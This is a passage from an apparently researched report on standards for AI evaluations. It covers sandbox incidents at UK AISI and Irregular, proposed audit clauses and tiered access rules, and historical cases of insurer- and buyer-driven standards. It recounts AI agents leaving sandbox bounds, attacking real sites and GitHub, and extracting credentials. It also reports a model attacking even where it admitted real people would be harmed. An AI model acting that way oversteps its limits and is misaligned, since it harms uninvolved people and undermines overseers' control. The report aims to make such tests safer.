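No agent broke out of the sandbox or attacked UK AISI's own systems, so host isolation worked. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that the institute had used no network isolation. Willison (2026) called attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that the filters were also off.

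A technical limit on internet use would have helped more than any other possible clause. The agents needed the internet to download tools, and UK AISI could have stored copies of those tools inside the sandbox. A list of approved sites might not have been enough, because an evaluator might well approve GitHub as a source of tools, and the worst attack took place there. The clause would have to limit actions as well as sites, so that an agent could download code but not open accounts or post messages.

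Other clauses would have helped less. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. A check that every task was solvable as written should have caught this, but some agents also misbehaved with correct instructions. Live monitoring would have shortened the incident. The activity began on 25 July, but general security monitoring did not flag unusual traffic until 28 July. Staff then stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

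According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt also did not explain how the agents could use the internet, although it identified the networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits. A clearer prompt might have prevented some of the actions, but it would be a weak barrier by itself. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulations of the test, the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

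### Irregular's invented company

Irregular, which tests models for security risks before release, built a scenario in which an agent helps a malicious employee reach a company's private data. It invented a name for the company and checked that nobody was using it, but missed a little-known real domain with that name. Irregular also told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In a few runs, models attacked the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the models extracted credentials and got into a database.

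A connection test would have caught the fault. Before the evaluation, someone tries to open an ordinary outside website from inside the sandbox and confirms that the attempt fails. A small set of trial runs would almost certainly have missed the fault, because Irregular found such incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Even at a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, 20 runs would have only a 0.2% chance of revealing it. But Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a release, and at the same rate, 5,000 runs would have a 39% chance of producing at least one incident.

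Checking the invented name again might have revealed the real domain. Irregular now recommends checking before each run because people often register new domains. An evaluator can be more certain by registering the name herself or by using an ending such as ".test", which nobody can register on the public internet. But the agent may take ".test" as a sign of a test. One model also strayed to a different site with a similar name. A name check would have missed this, but the connection test would have covered it too.

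The refund evaluator faces a smaller version of the same risk. If she invents an email address for a simulated customer and the sandbox can send email, a real person with that address may receive messages about a lamp.

Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported that some of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped a sandbox, broke into another company's servers and stole confidential information, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face security incident.

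### Clauses an auditor could check

The table turns these lessons into ten clauses. The time limits are examples that a committee would have to debate.

| Clause | Possible wording | What an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks | A person or program completes every task by a permitted route before testing | Logs of the solutions |
| Clean reset | Restore the same saved state before every trial, including any outside accounts | Starting states from several trials |
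| Fixed versions | Record every model, tool and data version, and freeze those under the evaluator's control | The list, and a rerun by someone else |
| Answers out of reach | Keep answers and grading code outside the sandbox | Attempts to read or change them from inside |
| No live credentials | Use only fake or test keys, which expire when the test ends | A scan of files and settings |
| Invented names | Before each batch of runs, check all invented companies, domains and addresses against real ones | Dated search results or proof of ownership |
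| Internet use | List permitted sites and actions, block the rest, and give the agent the same rules | Attempts to connect to blocked sites |
| Monitoring | Send an alert within five minutes of a connection outside the list | A drill with a deliberate breach |
| Stop conditions | State which events end the test, and be able to cut off the agent within one minute | A timed shutdown |
| Incident notice | Tell affected people within 24 hours of discovery and the model's developer within 72 | Contact list and incident records |

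The auditor can check most of these clauses by testing the sandbox directly, which gives stronger evidence than a signed statement that the evaluator "considered" isolation. The clause on versions has an unavoidable gap, because the refund evaluator can freeze her database but not a model that its developer hosts and updates. She can record the date and repeat a few tasks at the end to see whether the results have shifted.

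Monitoring is the hardest requirement to meet in a hacking test because the agent's permitted actions also look like attacks. According to Irregular, existing tools flag most of this legitimate activity. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 10,000 simulations, staff would have to check about 100 false alarms to find at most about one real incident. Connections are much easier to monitor in a closed test, where any outside connection is an error. If the evaluator allows general internet access, she has to judge what the agent is doing on each site instead.

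A 72-hour deadline for notice would also have required UK AISI to tell OpenAI about its incident sooner. UK AISI discovered the incident on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August, about three days after that deadline would have passed. The deadline for notifying affected people should be shorter, because they may need to change passwords.

Some of the clauses already appear in official advice. *Securing AI testing environments*, published on the Australian government's cyber security website in November 2026, recommends limited permissions, short-lived credentials and tests of emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. The guidance is for higher-risk tests of hacking ability, so someone evaluating refund agents would have to decide which parts apply. Irregular plans a white paper on best practice, and in October UK AISI said it would work with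 industry on technical practices for frontier AI.

### Whether realistic tests need the internet

Irregular still thinks some tests need controlled internet access. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg, in an article that Claims Journal republished, that evaluators need to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Real attackers use the internet, so a model may look less dangerous in a closed test than it would be in practice. For example, it may fail to use an unfamiliar attack tool only because it cannot look up the manual.

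The argument is reasonable, but Irregular's post doesn't estimate how much ability a closed test would miss. In the physics test described earlier, the best agent's scores with and without web search differed little. The difference could be larger for hacking, where success may depend on a recently published software flaw. An evaluator could measure this difference by running the same tasks with and without a stored copy of the relevant web pages.

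Live access makes a test less suitable for comparing models. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that comparing two models requires fixed, replayable or otherwise matched conditions. Scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research, depend on what the live web and the search service return that day. BrowseComp-Plus gives every model the same collection of checked documents, so a difference in scores is easier to attribute to the models. Zhu, Sun and colleagues accept live conditions for testing a complete agent system if the evaluator claims results only for those conditions.

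Matched environments can also reveal dangerous behaviour without putting real software maintainers at risk. In simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, as it had in the original incident. UK AISI, also using simulations, found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

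Such results are harder to interpret than a real attack, because the model is right to think that its victims are simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model's reasons for thinking so were often invalid, and they advise evaluators to treat the behaviour as important evidence anyway. A closed test is weaker evidence of whether an attack on a person would succeed, because a simulated maintainer might approve code that a real one would reject, or the reverse.

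On this evidence, evaluators should normally start with a matched environment and connect it to the internet only for a stated reason. UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has tightened its controls, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its evaluations.

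### A tiered rule

A standard could turn this into a rule under which tests with more access to the real world need stronger safeguards.

| Tier | What the agent can reach | Safeguards added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Closed | Fake services inside the sandbox | Connection test, clean reset, no live credentials |
| 2. Matched | Self-hosted copies of websites, tools and networks | Name checks; a list of differences from the originals |
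| 3. Filtered | Named outside sites, with limits on actions | Live monitoring, automatic stop, approval by a named person |
| 4. Open | The open internet or real people | A person watching throughout, dedicated test accounts, written reasons why tier 3 is not enough |

The rule works well for the refund agent, which needs only tier 1 or 2 until the shop tries it on real customers. It would also have improved UK AISI's test. The institute would have had to explain why its agents needed more than tool downloads, and someone would have been watching the test if it had still chosen tier 4.

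But the rule would have failed at Irregular, because on paper that test belonged in tier 1 or 2 and so would have had no live monitoring or automatic stop. The connection test should have revealed the mistake, but if someone had skipped it or done it badly, nothing else in those tiers would have stopped an agent with hacking skills from reaching the real site.

The rule therefore also has to account for what the agent could do if the boundary failed. A committee could give each test a hazard level from 1 to 4, based on whether the agent can run code, has attack tools and runs without its usual filters. The safeguards would then depend on the access tier or the hazard level, whichever was higher. Irregular's test would have had low access but a hazard level of 4, so it would have required monitoring and a person watching even if the evaluator believed the sandbox was closed.

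In the App Store test described earlier, by contrast, the agent had little power to do damage but had to deal with a real company. Tier 4 would require someone to watch the run, which takes little time for a single short task.

Watching thousands of hacking simulations would be expensive. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, so requiring committee approval for every run would make the work impossible. A committee could instead approve a set of runs that share one design and one model, and one person could watch many runs through a shared alarm. Weak safeguards also cause delays. After the July incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and it was not ready to resume most of its evaluations until around the start of October.

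Evaluators might also respond to the rule by choosing tier 1 to save money and then reporting that a model is harmless. The standard should require evaluators to state the tier whenever they make a claim about the limits of a model's ability, and to treat a result from a closed sandbox as a lower bound unless a comparison shows that access makes little difference.

Approvals should expire when the model changes. UK AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

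## How buyers and insurers brought about earlier professional standards

A sandbox rule has no force until someone with money at stake insists on it. Insurers insisted on rules for steam boilers and electrical goods, card networks for shops that take cards, and business customers for cloud suppliers. The companies that paid for laboratory safety studies and credit ratings, however, had little reason to want strict checks, and governments eventually intervened.

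Much of the record comes from histories that surviving organisations wrote about themselves. These histories are more reliable for dates than for who deserves the credit.

### Steam boilers

A boiler explosion in the 19th century could destroy the owner's factory and kill workers and passers-by. In the United States, 170 boilers exploded in 1880, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to insurance records quoted in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Most states required some form of inspection by law, but Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions*, from 1869, called it so inefficient "as almost to amount to nothing".

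Private boiler inspection began in England. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, steam users in Manchester formed an association that inspected boilers but did not pay for losses. According to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an English company combined inspection with insurance in 1859, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB) brought the combination to the United States in 1866. An early HSB customer with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid $40 to $60 a year. Owners who ran their boilers at higher pressure paid more.

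Fitch wrote for the fiftieth anniversary of American boiler insurance. By then, inspection took about half of all premiums, and he warned that an insurer who tried to save on it could see losses rise sharply. According to a table he reprints, inspectors found 178,992 defects in 1915 and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. They included 7,958 faulty pressure gauges and 40 boilers with no gauge, a defect about which two inspectors would rarely disagree.

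HSB also wrote standards for boilers. According to its own history, on the website of its owner Munich Re, these "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for design, manufacture and maintenance, though HSB gives no date for this. Brennan, in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, dates the standards to 1888, and the boiler makers' trade association adopted them under another name a year later, 23 years after HSB was founded.

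Lawmakers became more involved after a boiler destroyed the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, on 10 March 1905, killing 58 people and injuring 117. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) considers this accident one of the most important in proving the need for boiler laws. After another incident in 1906, a five-person board drafted short rules that the Massachusetts legislature endorsed. ASME began a national code in 1911 and published it in 1915. Only one of the eight committee members Brennan lists was an insurance engineer. The others included two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer and two professors.

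ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports that some manufacturers opposed pressure limits and that several railway managers wanted different inspection requirements. State rules also conflicted. One official described a boiler that already carried 22 stamps and would have needed an extension to fit two more. In 1919, state inspectors formed the National Board to enforce a single code, and by 1924 it had 338 commissioned inspectors. Today 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have written parts of the ASME code into law.

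It is hard to say how many explosions the insurers prevented. Fitch says inspection lowered losses, but he was writing for the insurance business. Careful owners may also have been more likely to buy insurance, and manufacturers were replacing wrought iron with steel in the same decades. The deaths in 1880 came 14 years after HSB opened, so voluntary insurance had not solved the problem by then.

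Locomotives give some evidence of what law could add, because the law reached boilers that insurers mostly did not. Locomotive boilers had exploded unusually often. A federal commission then required that it approve their design, construction and inspection, and Fitch reports a noticeable fall in explosions, though he had only a year or two of figures.

### Electrical goods

Fire insurers became alarmed about electricity when Chicago prepared for its 1893 World's Fair. The organisers had run miles of wiring through buildings faced with jute and plaster, and in 1892 the insurers considered refusing cover. They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, to inspect the wiring. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, the insurers agreed to write policies at least partly because of his inspections.

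Merrill's employer, an association of fire insurers in Boston, had earlier rejected his proposal for a testing system. He made much the same proposal in Chicago, but there the insurers had to decide whether to cover one enormous and unfamiliar risk. With money from insurers and some manufacturers, he founded the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). It signed its first test report in March 1894. In 1895 it ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test.

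UL published its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903, according to Underwriters Laboratories' *129 Years*. Testing had begun nine years earlier. This counts against a strict version of Abdu and Jacobs's view that a standard should come before the evaluation, although it helped the early testers that everyone agreed a lamp should not start a fire.

A UL label, introduced in 1906, showed that a product had met the requirements. To earn one, a product went through laboratory tests and review by a council of outside experts, and inspectors visited the factory to check that the goods on sale matched the sample. Many council members were insurance underwriters, and UL required them to have no personal or business conflict of interest. Testing took a month on average in 1916. Label output rose from 50 million a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1923.

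The insurers subsidised this work for more than two decades. Merrill put their contribution at a quarter of a million dollars and said he knew of no other business that had done as much for public welfare. UL and the insurers separated their finances in 1917, and UL then relied on fees from manufacturers. An official of the insurers' national board had worried that lawsuits over UL's findings would also involve the board. Merrill wanted UL to be independent of what some outsiders saw as the insurers' agenda.

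Manufacturers paid whether or not their product passed, and about half of the products failed. UL also refused to consult for manufacturers whose products failed, so it could not earn a second fee by fixing the problems it found. The failure rate, which comes from UL's own history, suggests that manufacturers were not simply buying labels, though it doesn't prove that UL failed the right products.

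The insurers' influence had a serious limit, because it protected people only against losses that the insurers bore. UL's first test was of asbestos paper, which proved fireproof but did not insulate well enough to justify the maker's claims. UL acknowledges in its history that it and the insurers later helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Fire insurers had good reason to like asbestos, because it reduced fire losses and they would not have paid for the lung disease it caused.

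Legal requirements supplemented this private system. The National Fire Protection Association built UL's findings into its codes, and US workplace rules now require approved laboratories to test certain products.

### Payment card security

If thieves steal card numbers from a shop, banks and card companies bear much of the loss. Visa announced security requirements for businesses that handle its cards in 1999 and began applying them in 2001, according to Worldpay, a payments company. Mastercard, American Express and Discover soon had their own programmes. Shops that accepted several cards had to follow several sets of rules, and many struggled to do so.

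According to Verizon's *The History of PCI Compliance*, Visa released the first version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in 2004 and then developed it with the other card brands. In September 2006, the five largest card companies founded a council, PCI SSC, to own the standard. The council's own timeline, *Celebrating 20 Years*, gives the same date. The move from one company's rules to a jointly owned standard took about seven years, compared with 49 for boilers.

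The card networks could move quickly because they controlled card payments, which every shop needed. They required compliance with PCI DSS in their contracts with banks, which passed the requirement on to shops, and a shop that refused could lose the ability to take cards. PCI DSS was already in wide use when a few US states, including Nevada, referred to it in their laws.

Visa's *Security Standards* lists twelve basic requirements in six groups, starting with a firewall and a ban on keeping default passwords. The council maintains the text, but Visa still does its own enforcement, so the five competing card companies can share the same requirements without having to agree on how to penalise a shop.

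These accounts come from companies that sell or run card services, and they don't show how much fraud the standard prevented. The networks also had an interest in making shops pay for security that partly protected the networks. PCI DSS is therefore strong evidence that a few powerful companies can bring about a standard by contract, but much weaker evidence that the standard was worth its cost.

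### SOC 2 reports

A company that hires a cloud supplier is still responsible to its own customers if the supplier loses their data. It usually cannot inspect the supplier's systems, so it asks for a report from an independent accountant. At first, companies often asked for a report under SAS 70, an auditing standard for controls that affect the hiring company's financial statements. They wanted the report to cover security and privacy too, although SAS 70 was never meant for that.

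The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) responded in 2011 with a new type of report, SOC 2. Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011), written by the chairman of an AICPA task force, presents SOC 2 as an answer to customers' needs and an opportunity for accountants to sell more services. The AICPA already had criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, as well as experienced auditors who could apply them.

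SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the supplier has described its system fairly and designed suitable controls. A type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, and describes the tests and their results. For example, in a type 1 report the accountant might confirm that the supplier has a sensible procedure for cancelling the passwords of staff who leave. For a type 2 report, the accountant would also check whether the supplier had cancelled them.

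The supplier pays for the report, and its management chooses the type, the period and which of the five subjects to cover. A cloud company that stores the refund shop's customer records could order a report on security that leaves out privacy, and the shop would have to notice the omission. The 2011 article tells management to consider what readers need, but says there is no generally accepted minimum period.

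Some accountants now worry about the quality of SOC reports. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes their concern that technology vendors are flooding the market with offers of quicker and cheaper reports. The AICPA has responded through peer review, in which accountants check other firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says reviewers need to look for the risks of high-volume work.

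The most serious accusations concern Delve, a company that sells help with compliance. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a group alleged draft reports contained conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence. Delve denies the allegations, which remain unproven. Even without fraud, a customer who needs only a document for the purchasing file has little reason to pay more for a supplier with a stricter auditor.

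The law plays a smaller part here than in the boiler case. States license the accountants, but customers decide whether to demand a report and which one to accept.

### Good Laboratory Practice

Makers of drugs and chemicals need safety studies to get their products approved. They run these studies themselves or pay a contract laboratory. A bad study mostly harms patients and consumers, who have no contract with the laboratory and may never connect an illness with a study done years before. The manufacturer will lose money if a dangerous product leads to lawsuits, but in the meantime a favourable result helps get the product to market.

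In the mid-1970s, US officials found false data and badly kept records in animal studies. One of the worst offenders was Industrial Bio-Test, then among the country's largest contract laboratories. Its clients had not stopped this, either because they did not know or did not look closely. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed Good Laboratory Practice rules in 1976, issued them in 1978 and put them into effect in 1979. The Environmental Protection Agency followed with its own in 1983.

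Under the FDA's rules, each study needs a written protocol and a named director. A quality assurance unit separate from the people running the study must check it, and the laboratory must keep the raw data. The FDA can inspect laboratories and disqualify those whose failures are serious enough. Most of these rules concern how a study is conducted and recorded, so a laboratory can follow all of them and still run a study too small to detect the harm, much as an evaluator can complete a reporting form for a badly designed test.

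The rules took only a few years because the FDA was already the most important reader of the studies. A manufacturer could not use a study to win approval if the FDA rejected it. Visa had a similar power, since it could refuse business to anyone who ignored its rules. Unlike Visa, the FDA was acting for people who could not make such a demand themselves.

### Credit ratings and the issuer-pays problem

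A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings by subscription. In the early 1970s the main agencies began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds, probably in part because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Charging issuers solved this free-rider problem, but it meant that the agencies were paid by the parties that wanted high ratings.

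Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their top ratings to many securities built from risky mortgages, and later downgraded a large share of them. Investors bore the losses. Many had relied on the ratings because the securities were too complicated to analyse cheaply, or because rules required them to hold highly rated assets. US regulators had used ratings in their capital rules for brokers since 1975. These rules created demand for high ratings, whether or not they were accurate.

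Issuers could also shop around for ratings. Suppose each of three agencies has a 20% chance of mistakenly giving a weak security its top grade, and their errors are independent. An issuer that asks one agency gets the top grade 20% of the time, while an issuer that asks all three and publishes only the highest grade gets it 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the time. This can happen even if every agency is honest. If agencies learn that strict ones lose business, the 20% chance of error will probably rise.

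UL's clients paid for its tests too, so who pays can't be the whole explanation. UL charged whether a product passed or failed, and its councils included insurers, who would have to pay for fires. A testing laboratory with 500 clients paying equal fees also loses only 0.2% of its income when one leaves, while an agency that depends equally on ten large banks loses 10%. A fee that doesn't depend on the result helps but isn't enough, because an unhappy client can still take next year's business elsewhere.

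Congress responded in 2010 with a law that gave the securities regulator more power over the rating agencies and required regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules. Issuers still pay for most ratings.

The same problem has shaped proposals for auditing AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. It also calls for a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would give auditors some reason not to be lenient.

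### When buyer demand worked

The table compares the cases on the points that seem to have mattered most.

| Case | Loss | Who could refuse | What a checker examines | Who pays the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Explosions, usually traceable to one boiler | Insurers, later states | Gauges, valves, plates | Insurer, from premiums |
| Electrical goods | Fires | Fire insurers acting together | Samples and factories | Insurers at first, then manufacturers, pass or fail |
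| Card security | Fraud, often traceable to a shop | Five card networks | Twelve technical requirements | Mostly the shop |
| SOC 2 | Data breaches and failures of service | Many separate customers | Controls within a scope the supplier chooses | Supplier |
| Laboratory studies | Illness, often years later | FDA and other regulators | Protocols, records and raw data | Government, for inspections |
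| Credit ratings | Defaults, rare in good years | Many separate investors | A forecast that may take years to test | Issuer |

Losses have to be frequent enough for someone to learn from them, but they don't have to be frequent for each customer. Suppose one boiler in 1,000 explodes each year. The owner of two boilers would expect an explosion once every 500 years and might reasonably think they were safe. An insurer of 50,000 boilers would see about 50 explosions a year and could work out which defects came before them.

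*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives reason to doubt that insurance prevents harm best when losses are frequent. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer, but he includes cases where insurance failed to reduce harm as well as cases where it succeeded. In studies of pollution insurance, cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased harm or reduced it only slightly. Cover for catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appeared to reduce harm. A catastrophe can bankrupt the insurer, which gives it a strong reason to inspect. Boilers had both advantages, because explosions were severe for the owner and common enough for the insurer to study.

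Someone must also be able to trace the loss to its cause, and asbestos losses did not meet this condition. Trout explains that workers exposed in the 1950s and 1960s brought costly claims decades later, when a higher premium could no longer change what the employer had done.

Concentration helped in the three clearest successes. HSB had no American competitor in boiler insurance for its first 17 years, the fire insurers worked through a national board, and five companies controlled the main card brands. Each group could keep enough of the benefit to justify the cost, as the insurer did in the earlier calculation about public goods. Trout finds that competition between insurers sometimes increases their efforts, so concentration is probably not always necessary. But SOC 2 customers, who are numerous and mostly small, have had much less control over the quality of what they asked for.

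A requirement also has to be checkable before the loss occurs. An inspector can see a missing gauge today, whereas investors may wait years to discover that a rating was too generous. PCI DSS and the boiler rules replaced the question "is this safe?" with narrower ones that an outsider could answer. But a shop can change every default password and still lose its customers' data through a fault that no requirement covers.

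Finally, the checker must be able to fail a product without losing much income. Boiler insurers met this condition best because they employed the inspectors and also paid for explosions, so passing a cracked plate could cost them money.

### What insurers could not do without law

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that private insurers have advantages in collecting the information needed for safety rules and could outperform governments in some areas. Opponents reply that insurance makes people less careful (moral hazard), and that most of what insurers do only offsets this effect. Both can be right, and the net effect depends on whether insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. In a US study that Trout cites, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. Safer drivers were also more likely to agree, so the offer might work less well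 on others.

Law affects whether an insurer profits from reducing harm or only from reducing claims. Trout describes cyber insurers who hire lawyers to hide damaging information, and employment insurers who coach companies on avoiding lawsuits. These methods can lower the insurer's costs while leaving the public no safer, or less safe. Trout thinks clear and strict liability makes these methods less attractive, because there is less to argue about in court. A boiler policy that covered the owner's own factory had a similar advantage, because lawyers could not dispute that the building had been destroyed.

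Insurers sometimes pushed for stricter laws, so private demand could support legislation rather than replace it. For example, they lobbied for compulsory airbags in new cars, which would reduce injuries among drivers, whichever company insured them.

The threat of sharing a loss after an accident may not be enough to make companies act in advance. From 1975, US nuclear operators had to help pay for one another's major accidents. But according to Trout, they created an effective body to regulate themselves only after the Three Mile Island accident, and after they had begun paying premiums upfront. The Brockton disaster also led to stronger boiler laws. In both industries, people had understood the danger well before the disaster.

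### The cases that left no history

Boilers, electrical goods, card security and SOC 2 are easy to study because the standards still exist. Studying only these cases makes buyer demand look more reliable than it is. Suppose 40 industries met all the conditions above and only four produced a lasting standard. Someone who studied only those four would find the conditions present every time and might conclude that they guarantee a lasting standard, even though 36 of the 40 industries did not produce one.

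Some of the failures were recorded. Boston's insurers turned Merrill down, and without the fair he might have stayed an inspector. HSB's first American competitor, founded in 1883, went out of business after what Fitch calls a "brief and somewhat erratic career". We can't tell from these two cases how many other proposals disappeared before anyone recorded them.

Cyber insurance is a more useful counterexample because it met several of the conditions. Insurers pay for the losses and can refuse cover, yet Trout finds that they have struggled to coordinate security. Attackers' tactics and the technology keep changing, and a company that improves its defences may only send the attacker to its neighbour. Cyber insurers were still trying to standardise and pool their incident reports in 2025, whereas HSB could use the same list of boiler defects year after year because the defects did not change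 in response to inspections.

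## Who would demand and pay for AI evaluation standards

Insurers, governments and the companies that develop or use AI now ask for outside checks on it. Most want an audit, a certificate or a qualified auditor, and few specify how to run a test. They could therefore pay for a lot of auditing without anyone writing a test standard.

| Source of demand | What it asks for in late 2026 | Test method or certificate? |
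|---|---|---|
| Companies that deploy AI | Evidence about their own applications | They need a method, but agree a new one with each evaluator |
| Insurers | Certification that includes regular tests of AI agents, from one specialist insurer | Some of both |
| Governments | Little as buyers; the US government has ordered a classified benchmark for other reasons | A method, but a secret one |
| AI developers | An external auditor, or help with their own tests | No common method |
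| Legislators | Annual audits and registered auditors | Mostly checks on a company's controls |

### Companies that deploy AI

Fathom interviewed companies that deploy AI before it spoke to evaluators. These companies had built their own safeguards largely from scratch. They wanted independent evidence that they could show to others, but had no reliable way to find it or judge its quality. When a very large company needs an evaluator, it calls one of a handful of well-known ones.

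These companies need a test method, but each pays for its own. Chowdhury told Fathom that in every project she helps the client define what counts as good, so results can't be compared across projects. Some clients are also unsure what they are buying. Patrick Sullivan, of the compliance firm A-LIGN, points out that "AI audit" can mean a review of a company's governance or a test for unintended bias. If the refund shop ordered an "AI audit", it might get a review of who approves changes to its refund policy, with no refunds tested.

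A pilot in Singapore provides firmer evidence, because companies submitted real applications to outside testers. The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit owned by a Singapore government agency, brought together 16 testing firms and 17 organisations that used generative AI. The rules required technical tests of the whole application and excluded checks on whether a company had followed a process.

The testers used standard benchmarks for only five of the 17 applications. For an airport's chatbot, they measured, among other things, how often it refused questions it should have answered. For a recruitment tool, they compared results by sex and race. The same rules on sampling, grading and reporting could cover both applications, though no fixed set of tasks would suit both. The participants asked for industry standards on what to test and how, and for a way to accredit testers.

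The pilot doesn't show how much they would pay for either. The companies had volunteered, nobody had to reject a product that did badly, and the foundation did not ask to see the results. Only three of the applications used a language model to direct an agent's work, so the pilot also provides little evidence about agents like the refund shop's.

Other buyers ask for less. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, investors now require evidence of assurance before they fund a company, and purchasing teams are beginning to write AI governance into contracts. A supplier might satisfy both with a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, but the shop could not learn from it how often an agent pays the wrong customer. The UK's national accreditation body, UKAS, is working on accreditation for the firms that issue these certificates.

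### Insurers

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, comes closest to the boiler insurers' approach. In October 2026 it began offering AIUC-1, its certification for AI agents, together with the AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2. The two organisations call the joint offering the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

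Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes the service as a SOC 2 examination plus technical tests of agents, which testers repeat every quarter. A buyer would learn about the supplier's controls and get evidence that someone had tested the agent. To compare two certified agents, the buyer would still need to know how many trials each tester ran and what they counted as a pass. Quarterly tests are also infrequent for software that changes often. An agent updated every week would change about 13 times between tests.

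An insurer that pays claims on the AI agents it certifies has a good reason to be strict. That reason disappears if a supplier buys only the certificate and gets its insurance from another company.

Ordinary insurance could create more demand, depending on whether it covers AI. Some insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly "one way or the other". If the shop's agent reveals a customer's address to a stranger and the shop's policy covers the loss, its insurer has a reason to ask how the shop tested the agent. If the policy excludes AI, the shop might buy special cover from an insurer that could require a test, or it might go uninsured, and nobody would ask for one. Until governments decide, both the ordinary and the specialist insurer can put off asking for tests.

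Two of the paper's contributors work for AIUC, which would benefit from demand for specialist insurance. But the recommendation does not favour exclusions, and a decision either to cover or to exclude would make it clearer who has to pay.

Evaluators need insurance too. If an agent passes an evaluation and later causes harm, it is unclear whether the evaluator, the developer or the company using it is liable. Fathom argues that this uncertainty discourages people from becoming evaluators and leaves insurers little basis for pricing coverage. A written test method would help, because a court could ask whether the evaluator had followed it.

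### Governments as buyers

Governments buy enough AI to insist on a standard. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the frontier AI they buy, with the strictest rules for areas such as health and defence. They also want government contracts to require frontier AI companies to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. These are proposals, not descriptions of what governments require now.

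The US government has ordered a test method, but not for deciding what to buy. In June 2026 a presidential order told several agencies to set up a classified benchmarking process within 60 days, according to Defense One (2026). The National Security Agency would use it to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The Center for American Progress describes a voluntary framework for developers of these models. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

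It makes sense to keep the tasks secret, because developers could train models on published tasks and some tasks might help attackers. But outside evaluators can't use or criticise a method they have never seen. The government could publish the number of trials, the scoring rule and the elicitation budget without revealing the tasks.

### AI developers

Developers already pay for outside tests, often because they need specialists or extra capacity during busy periods. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this work serves more to supplement the developer's own tests than to judge its safety claims. A developer that hires biologists for a month for this purpose has little need for a method that would let the public compare its model with a competitor's.

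In September 2026, six developers also promised more formal checks by signing a voluntary accord with the White House. The accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

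The deadlines came in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could be hired a month before the standards are in place. Each company would write its own standards, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the accord could still produce a common method.

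Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound, because a developer could keep its promise by hiring either a complete outsider or the firm that designed its controls.

### Legislators

US states have gone further than the federal government. The table shows the main measures as of early December 2026.

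| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
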